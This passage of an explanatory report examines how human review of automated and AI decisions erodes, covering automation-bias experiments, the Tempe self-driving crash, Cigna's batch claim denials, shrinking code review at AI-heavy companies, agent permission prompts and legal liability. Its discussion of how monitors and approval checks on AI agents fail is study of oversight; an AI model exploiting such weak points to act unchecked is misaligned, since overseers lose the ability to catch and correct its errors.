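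Experiments with students have had more success. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. The students with the aid had little reason to check the gauges and map because they answered to no one. They missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the gauges and map, which they knew were always right, contradicted the aid.

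Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer errors of both types when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

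So an instruction that makes people accountable reduces errors in some cases but not others. One possible reason is that professional pilots already feel responsible for a safe flight, so a researcher's instruction adds little, while students who take part for course credit have more room to improve. A refund reviewer probably falls between them, and may move closer to the students after a year of nobody asking about her approvals.

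The automation in all these experiments failed far more often than the refund office's AI did after its upgrade. When an aid is wrong in 20% of cases, an accountable person soon sees errors that give them a reason to stay alert. The refund reviewer would rarely see one.

### Answering for the steps or for the result

A manager can hold a reviewer accountable for whether a decision turned out right (outcome accountability) or for how the reviewer reached it (process accountability). Researchers disagree about which works better.

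In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a much-cited review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock favoured process accountability, but only under certain conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone who is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they do not know what that person would like to hear.

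A refund office could easily fail to meet these conditions. If the reviewer knows that her manager dislikes overrides, the easiest way to satisfy him is to approve everything. If he questions her only after she has signed, she may put her effort into defending the decision instead of reconsidering it. She could end up approving more decisions unread under such a manager than if she answered to no one.

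Le and Kunz reach a different conclusion from their sixth experiment, in which 241 participants handled a warranty claim for a television. The AI had drafted a letter blaming the customer's electricity supply, although a diagnostic report said the fault might lie in the television's internal power unit. Le and Kunz told some participants that they would be judged on following the company's review procedures, whatever the outcome (process accountability), and told the others that they would be judged on results, including customer satisfaction (outcome accountability). More complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong AI output under process accountability, but this link disappeared under outcome accountability.

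Participants of average complacency were about equally inclined to accept wrong output under outcome and process accountability, and the small estimated difference favoured process accountability. By the same estimates, outcome accountability would have helped the most complacent participants and made the least complacent ones slightly worse. Kunz and Le's advice to emphasise outcomes therefore rests on a change in who makes errors, and the experiment provides no good evidence that outcome accountability changed the total number of errors.

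The two sides also use "process" differently. Participants in the warranty experiment had to follow a procedure, which someone can do by ticking boxes. In the research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people had to explain their reasoning to another person. A reviewer can confirm that she completed step four without opening the email, but she has to open it to state which date she relied on and where she found it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students answer for accuracy and overall performance but did not compare this with a duty to explain their reasoning, so their results do not clearly support either side.

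The effect of accountability also depends on the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece of information counted separately. It lost this advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. The proposed explanation is that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis but not judgements that rely on the overall pattern.

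Reviewing a refund claim can involve checking a single fact, such as whether an email arrived before the deadline, and having to explain how she checked it should help the reviewer. Recognising a fraudulent claim, however, may depend on an unusual combination of product, address and photograph, none of which would be suspicious alone. An experienced reviewer might notice such a claim without being able to explain why, so having to justify every step might not help her and could even make her ignore a correct suspicion.

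Patil, Vieider and Tetlock also warn in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that the experiments favouring process accountability have limitations. One is that a researcher decides in advance what good reasoning looks like and meets each participant once, whereas an employee has years to learn which explanations satisfy her manager.

The inspection game gives another reason to prefer process accountability, and this reason grows stronger as the AI improves. In the game, the manager can penalise the reviewer only if he finds an error, and errors become rare. Suppose instead that he can tell whether she read a file, and that each unread file he finds costs her €50. She reads if $a \times 50$ exceeds €1.50, so an audit rate just over 3% is enough. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so the same audit rate works whether that error rate is 2%, 0.2% or 0.02%.

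Outcome accountability weakens as the AI improves, because a reviewer who signs everything unread is then right almost every time. The warranty experiment could not show this. The AI's letter was wrong every time, so participants who worried about the outcome had good reason to read it closely.

Much depends on whether the manager can tell if the reviewer read carefully. A software log can show that she opened the email and kept it on the screen for two minutes, but she may have been on the phone. If he relies on the log, she may learn to leave files open. Asking her to explain a few decisions in detail gives him better evidence but takes more of his time. He also needs a reason to check, and if the errors do him little harm, he may not check even when an audit takes little effort.

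### The test car in Tempe

A fatal accident shows what can happen when a company records its employees supervising an automated system but rarely reviews the recordings. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

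The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed its braking to handle. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene.

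The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators found that she had looked away from the road for 34% of the trip, including 23 times in the last three minutes, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. They also concluded that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and avoid her, so in the terms of the refund office, this was an error that a careful check could have caught.

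The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed the company's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. At the hearing in November 2019, the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, 2019). According to SiliconANGLE (2019), Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager at the time of the collision.

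Two of Uber's decisions are relevant to whether an operator could expect to be checked. The company had originally put two employees in each test car and later reduced this to one. It had also installed a camera facing the operator so that supervisors could check afterwards whether she had watched the road. The NTSB's full accident report found that they rarely checked, and that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse.

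A colleague in the next seat would have seen the phone straight away, since watching a video is much harder to hide than a wandering mind. When Uber removed the second operator, it removed the only person who could notice the distraction in time to act. A second person doesn't always make monitoring safer, though, because each may rely on the other, as Le and Kunz suspect happened among the clinic's team members.

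The camera let Uber audit the process easily. The recordings showed where the operator was looking at every moment, so supervisors could check her attention without waiting for a crash or near miss. If she had looked away for a third of the time on earlier trips too, a supervisor who viewed ten random moments from one of them would have had a 98% chance of catching her at least once.

The operator may have looked at her phone because she expected nobody to watch the recordings, but that is an inference, not one of the NTSB's findings. She might have done the same under closer supervision. A single accident can't show how much difference regular audits would have made, particularly since the car's own failures also contributed. The case does show that the ability to audit does little good if nobody uses it.

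The NTSB also counted insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department among the factors that contributed to the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described limited public oversight alongside the operator's lapses and lax management. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing such cars and to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. An outside authority can demand audits that a manager would not find worthwhile, which matters when the people at risk are pedestrians.

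Uber suspended its tests after the crash. When it resumed them in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car. Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator was later charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

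## How the AI's speed removes the time to review

Uber's operator in Tempe had one car to watch, while the reviewer in the refund office has 1,000 claims a day. Checking them all carefully, at three minutes each, would take her fifty hours. An eight-hour shift with no breaks gives her an average of 28.8 seconds per claim. If the company gives the AI more claims without adding reviewers, the AI doesn't slow down, but she has less time for each claim.

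A half-minute check can catch much less than a sixth of the errors a careful check would. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to open the receipt, photographs and correspondence, and the share of errors she catches grows in proportion to the time she has left. At the 2% error rate, she would catch an average of about 0.9 errors out of the day's 20 by giving every claim 28.8 seconds, and 2.6 by checking 160 claims properly. A quick look at everything works better only if many errors are obvious at a glance, such as a €4,000 refund for a €40 kettle.

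### Four ways to handle 1,000 claims

The office can hire more reviewers, slow the AI down to the reviewer's pace, check a sample and openly release the rest unchecked, or have the reviewer sign everything without reading it. The table uses the 2% error rate and assumes that signing an item without reading it takes five seconds.

| Choice | Staff hours a day | Claims sent out | Claims per staff hour | Errors that reach customers |
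|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Slow the AI down | 8 | 160 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Check a sample of 160 | 8 | 1,000 | 125 | 17.4 |
| Sign everything unread | 1.4 | 1,000 | 720 | 20 |

Hiring more reviewers can be worth the money. If one AI error in a hundred is severe and the AI's error rate is 2%, each careful check gains the company €2.91 after paying for the reviewer's time, so the 840 additional checks would gain it about €2,400 a day. But if a manager's superiors judge him by claims per staff hour, hiring would lower his figure to 20. Slowing the AI down would lower it by the same amount and add 840 claims a day to the queue. After one working week, a single reviewer would need more than five weeks to clear that queue.

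An office that checks only a sample of claims sends out as many as one that signs them all unread, but someone has to state openly that 840 of them go out without review. Sampling may not be allowed where a law or contract requires a person to review every case. Signing claims unread meets that requirement on paper and keeps output as high as possible.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when reviewers are short of time and have productivity targets to meet, they start to accept the AI's decisions routinely instead of scrutinizing them. Spatola is a social psychologist and draws on his own research into how people rely on automated advice, but the article is an opinion piece, and he doesn't estimate how much of this change is due to time pressure.

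### Claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

Former employees of the American health insurer Cigna said its doctors signed denials in batches without seeing the patients' records, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023. The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the claim's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to one of the company's doctors. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

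According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which at three minutes each would have taken about three years of full-time work.

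PxDx is a matching rule, not a modern AI system, but it creates the same problem for the person who signs. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna could not openly leave the decision to a computer. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every denial would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

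The savings depended on skipping the review. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than the cost of an ordinary denial, so denying these claims would probably have lost money if doctors had reviewed them in the usual way.

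Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the errors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

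ProPublica later reported that a congressional letter to Cigna cited a related programme in which appeals overturned about 80% of contested denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure is weak evidence about uncontested denials.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in Becker's, covers the company's later response to the article and to a class action that two members filed in California on 24 July 2023. According to HealthLeaders, Cigna had refused to pay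 for an ultrasound for one of them and a vitamin D test for the other. They allege that PxDx let the company bypass the individual review the law requires. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and much of the reporting relies on anonymous former employees.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they offer better evidence of what happens when AI speeds up the work. Developers usually submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

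| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Each developer submitted, on average, 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute only part of this increase, a factor of about 1.5, to AI. The number of active developers also rose, so the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. Only 1.5 times as many people reviewed pull requests, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

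People did more reviewing in total than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had about 310. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65.

Some of this was open delegation. The company relied more on AI reviewers and, late in the study, began to approve some changes automatically, without claiming that a person had read them. Nominal review is more likely among the pull requests that a person approved without a comment. Their share stayed at about half, but the number of these silent approvals per month roughly doubled for the median reviewer. A reviewer may also stay silent because she read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

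The reviewers do not seem to have treated AI-written code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the volume of code and changes in company policy, rather than from a belief that AI-written code needs less checking.

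Reviewers didn't get faster at careful review either. Among merged pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from the first saved change to merging in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending fewer pull requests through that kind of review.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged, declined slightly. This is reasonable evidence that weaker review did not cause a sudden rise in faults that people notice quickly and consider bad enough to undo.

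A steady revert rate is weak evidence that review still works. Suppose that 5 in 100 changes contain a serious fault and review catches 3 of them, which leaves 2 to revert. If the AI improves so that only 2.5 in 100 changes contain a serious fault, but review catches only 0.5, there are still 2 to revert, even though the catch rate has dropped from 60% to 20%. Improvements in the AI can mask worse review in this way until the AI is given a type of task on which it makes more mistakes.

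The number of faults can also grow even if the revert rate is stable. If the rate had stayed the same while the company's volume tripled, developers would have undone three times as many changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times as AI use increased, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Many faults never lead to a revert. A developer may repair a fault with another change, or nobody may notice it for months. Some code works correctly but is so hard to understand that later changes take longer. The study found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the data did not show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In a separate check, developers who merged AI-written code were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code base within a week. Their submissions of new features increased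 by almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than specifically repairing mistakes. This check would miss any fault that a colleague fixed.

The merge rate is an even weaker measure of review quality, because it rises when reviewers approve whatever they receive, just as the override count in the refund office falls. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat.

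The company had many newer projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though people merged them faster. They may have been merged faster because the agents made smaller, simpler changes.

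*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight.

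By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. This suggests that reviewers read less closely, but AI tools may also use more lines to do the same work, which would lower the figure even if reviewers were just as careful. Undetected AI use might explain the similar decline in the other pull requests.

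### Who reads the code at AI laboratories

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. But a human reviewer still has to read those lines. If an engineer used to spend one hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours.

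Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes before they are merged. The company tested the reviewer on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the test suggests that an AI reviewer can catch some of what people miss. It doesn't show how many bugs would get through if the AI reviewer replaced people. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

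Research is moving in the same direction. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. A researcher who reads every line and one who looks only at the final chart could both be supervising work that Claude leads.

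Close supervision becomes harder still when many agents run at once. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, moving towards the fourth. In the third stage, people step in only for exceptions. In the fourth, other agents start most of the work, and hundreds or thousands run at a time. Those figures describe where he thinks the company is heading and are not a count of its agents. Even with 100 agents, a person who divided an eight-hour day equally among them would have less than five minutes for each.

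Some employees say they have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of AI's work. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, said that people have to ask one copy of the company's model to read another's output, and that they were still reading the code themselves about one model generation ago. These are remarks by individuals, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how well its staff understand the code they approve.

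### Approving an agent's actions one by one

For developers who use AI agents, the problem is spread over many small decisions, because the agent may ask for permission many times during one task. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, someone who answers 100 requests in a day refuses about three, though she may have had reason to refuse ten.

jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's usage study, gives figures for how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 or more. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

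Experienced users may be supervising better, since they no longer have to attend to harmless commands and may have learned which signs of trouble matter. But their higher interruption rate doesn't prove it, because someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request. Suppose that, in 100 turns, a newcomer interrupts the agent in 5 and refuses a request in 10 others, while an experienced user who receives no requests interrupts it in 9. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but steps in during only 9 turns, compared with the newcomer's 15.

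The comparison also involves different people, since those who reach 750 sessions have presumably found the agent useful and may give it different tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. Most stretches of work are also short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Fading attention is more of a concern in the rare runs that last over 45 minutes.

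A decline in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and treats this as evidence that the code works. Claude may well be making fewer mistakes, and staff may be giving it clearer instructions. But an engineer who used to watch one agent and now runs five would also correct each one less often. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to know how many of the agents' mistakes went uncorrected.

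Anthropic's measure of success has the same weakness. Another copy of Claude judges whether Claude clearly succeeded in a session without needing corrections, so if both the engineer and the judge overlook a mistake, the session counts as a success. By this measure, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions with the most open-ended tasks by May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

A single approval can also cover more work than before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject. Experts therefore have more work to review each time, although they may also be better at judging it.

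Automatic screening can reduce the number of requests, and Anthropic now uses it by default on several plans. It temporarily remained optional on the Enterprise plan so that administrators could review the change.

Seeing fewer requests could make it easier for a user to take each one seriously. Suppose 30 of 1,000 actions should be refused, and an automatic check lets 900 through, including 5 of those 30. The user then sees 100 requests, and 25 of them should be refused. That is one in four, instead of about one in 33, so she has much more reason to read them. But she never sees the other 5, so she can't refuse them.

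The timing of the request also matters. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that an agent should ask for approval before it does something serious or hard to undo. If it asks after sending a payment, the reviewer can no longer prevent the payment. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found that 40 clearly described how the agents' access to tools was controlled, but only 6 clearly described where a person or rule could stop them. The developers may have had controls they didn't publish, but an outsider usually couldn't tell from these documents when anyone could stop an agent.

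## Who is held responsible for a decision the reviewer only signed

Suppose the customer with the coffee machine takes the company to a consumer tribunal, which orders the company to pay. The reviewer signed the refusal after only five seconds. She may feel that the AI made the mistake, while her manager may blame her because she signed. The feeling of responsibility, the blame and the legal liability can therefore fall on different people or organisations. How responsible the reviewer feels affects how carefully she reads the next file, while blame and liability determine who suffers once an error comes to light.

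### When the AI has a job title

Some companies now describe their AI agents as colleagues and give them names and job descriptions. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In the paper's invented example, an AI employee matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a human manager must sign before any money goes out. That manager's position is much like the refund reviewer's.

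The researchers then ran an experiment with 857 of these managers and analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or five budgets that contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on the manager's team, and a third that it was Alex, a recently hired person. The documents were the same for all three groups.

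Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did seem to affect managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organisation charts. The table covers only this subgroup. Its figures for the AI employee label are the average under the AI tool label plus the estimated effect of the AI employee label.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
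|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 44 | 37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that marked real errors. It fell by 7 points, or 16%.

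Wiles thinks people feel responsible for what they make with a tool, but less so for what a colleague hands them. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve, whose user might then blame Steve for a mistake. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an organisation with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made them. Wiles points out in Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) that managers can also blame the technical team or the executives who introduced the AI.

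The subgroup result depends on few people. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such organisations, the subgroup had about 190 members, or a little over 60 per label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the companies themselves decided whether to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger and more often in technology or finance, so something else about them might explain why the label mattered there.

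Wiles and colleagues checked for this by also dividing the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these divisions reproduced the pattern. That makes the organisation chart a more plausible explanation, but testing four divisions also made it more likely that at least one would show a pattern by chance. If the label had the same effect on accuracy in both kinds of organisation, a difference as large as theirs would still appear about 3% of the time in one comparison, and roughly one time in eight in at least one of four. The difference in requests for further review is more convincing, because it would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time in one comparison. The evidence that managers felt less responsible is the weakest, because that result would appear by chance 6% to 8% of the time.

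The accuracy estimate hardly changed in later versions of the paper. HCAMag, citing a July 2026 version, reports a 16% drop. Heil, citing a newer version, reports 17% in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary that shares the paper's main title. Heil adds that this subgroup comparison wasn't the main one the researchers registered in advance. Some public accounts don't mention the subgroup. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers worked on the study, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, as if this applied to all of them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effect as general.

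Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers who asked for another review were shifting responsibility to someone else. The experiment's rules suggest that they may instead have known their own review was poor. Managers gained three reward tickets if they asked after finding fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they asked after finding more than half. Since the average manager found well under half, asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, managers with the AI employee label made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those with the AI tool label.

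It is unknown whether the extra review would make up for the errors they missed, because the researchers didn't observe it. In the refund office, the request would go to the manager, who after the upgrade loses money on every re-check.

It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible made managers less careful. They divided up the responsibility after they finished, so those who suspected they had missed a lot may have wanted to share the blame.

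### The nearest person takes the blame

A reviewer who felt little responsibility when she signed may still take most of the blame later. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for it, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

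One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, and traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

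Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a confusing moment. Elish worries that people remember the operator's last mistake much better than the design that made it likely.

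The Tempe crash only partly fits her description. Investigators faulted both Uber and the operator, but prosecutors charged only the operator. However, the operator did control whether she looked at the road.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people blame the human more readily. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge invented crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. Participants mainly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. An AI error that a reviewer signs resembles the case with two mistakes, although judging strangers in a story is different from judging a colleague.

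Business leaders disagree about whom to blame when AI makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 of them. About a quarter blamed the employee using the AI, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. Only around 10% blamed the company that supplied the AI, and about as many were unsure. A reviewer therefore can't easily predict whether she will be blamed for an error in a decision she signed.

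Developers can also push responsibility towards the user. Passi and Singh criticise OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, which assured users that they were always in control because the agent would ask permission before doing anything consequential. A permission request gives the user a chance to stop the agent, but it also records her consent, even if she has approved so many harmless requests that she no longer reads them.

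At the 2% error rate, the refund reviewer signs about 17 wrong decisions a day even if she works carefully for a full shift, or more than 4,300 in a year of 250 working days. If one error in a hundred is severe, she signs more than 40 severe errors a year. After any serious accident, the company could find her signature on the file.

### A signature as a duty accepted for pay

There is a case for holding the reviewer responsible, because she accepted a job that consists of checking. Companies pay auditors and pharmacists partly to answer for work that other people prepared, and when they approve something they should have stopped, we don't usually say they are taking the blame for someone else's failure. By signing, the reviewer assures the customer that a person has examined the claim, which is false if she hasn't read it. Excusing her because the AI is usually right would also remove one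 of the few reasons she has to open the file.

This is a good reply when the reviewer could have done what she signed for. If she had opened the coffee machine claim and ignored the email from day 28, she would deserve some of the blame. But if the claim was among the 840 she had no time to check, checking it would have meant neglecting another, and accepting pay for the job didn't give her more time.

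She could still have told her manager that she was signing claims unread, or refused to sign them. By staying silent, she helped the company keep a false record, and she bears some responsibility for that. How much depends on how much she would have lost by speaking up. Refusing would have kept her conscience clear, but it would not have protected the customers if the company had replaced her with someone who signs.

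Her pay also suggests a limit to her responsibility. At €30 an hour, she earns €240 a day, while the 17 or so errors that go out under her name cost about €3,500 even if none is severe. A duty she accepts at that wage can reasonably include making an honest effort and reporting honestly what she checked, but it can't include covering the losses.

### Who pays when the decision is wrong

The law also mostly places the losses on the employer. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom its employees harm through negligence at work. Some also limit what the employer can recover from the employee. German labour courts, for example, normally spare employees from paying anything for slight negligence. Individuals can still face prosecution or professional discipline, so a doctor who signs a decision risks more than a refund clerk does.

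A company can be liable for an AI's mistake even if nobody signed off on the AI's output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. Air Canada refused to give him the refund. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

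The reviewer's signature therefore doesn't usually affect whether the company has to pay, but it can affect which rules apply to the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22 may not apply if a human takes part in the decision, so companies have a reason to add a reviewer.

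Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data, so signing a file unread does not meet the standard.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

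The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person add the last step. But it doesn't settle how a court should treat a very accurate AI. A reviewer who checks every file carefully will approve almost all of the AI's decisions, so both she and a reviewer who reads nothing could appear to draw strongly on it. A court would have to look at what each reviewer did with the file.

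### What reviewers must be able to do

Other laws try to define real human involvement more directly.

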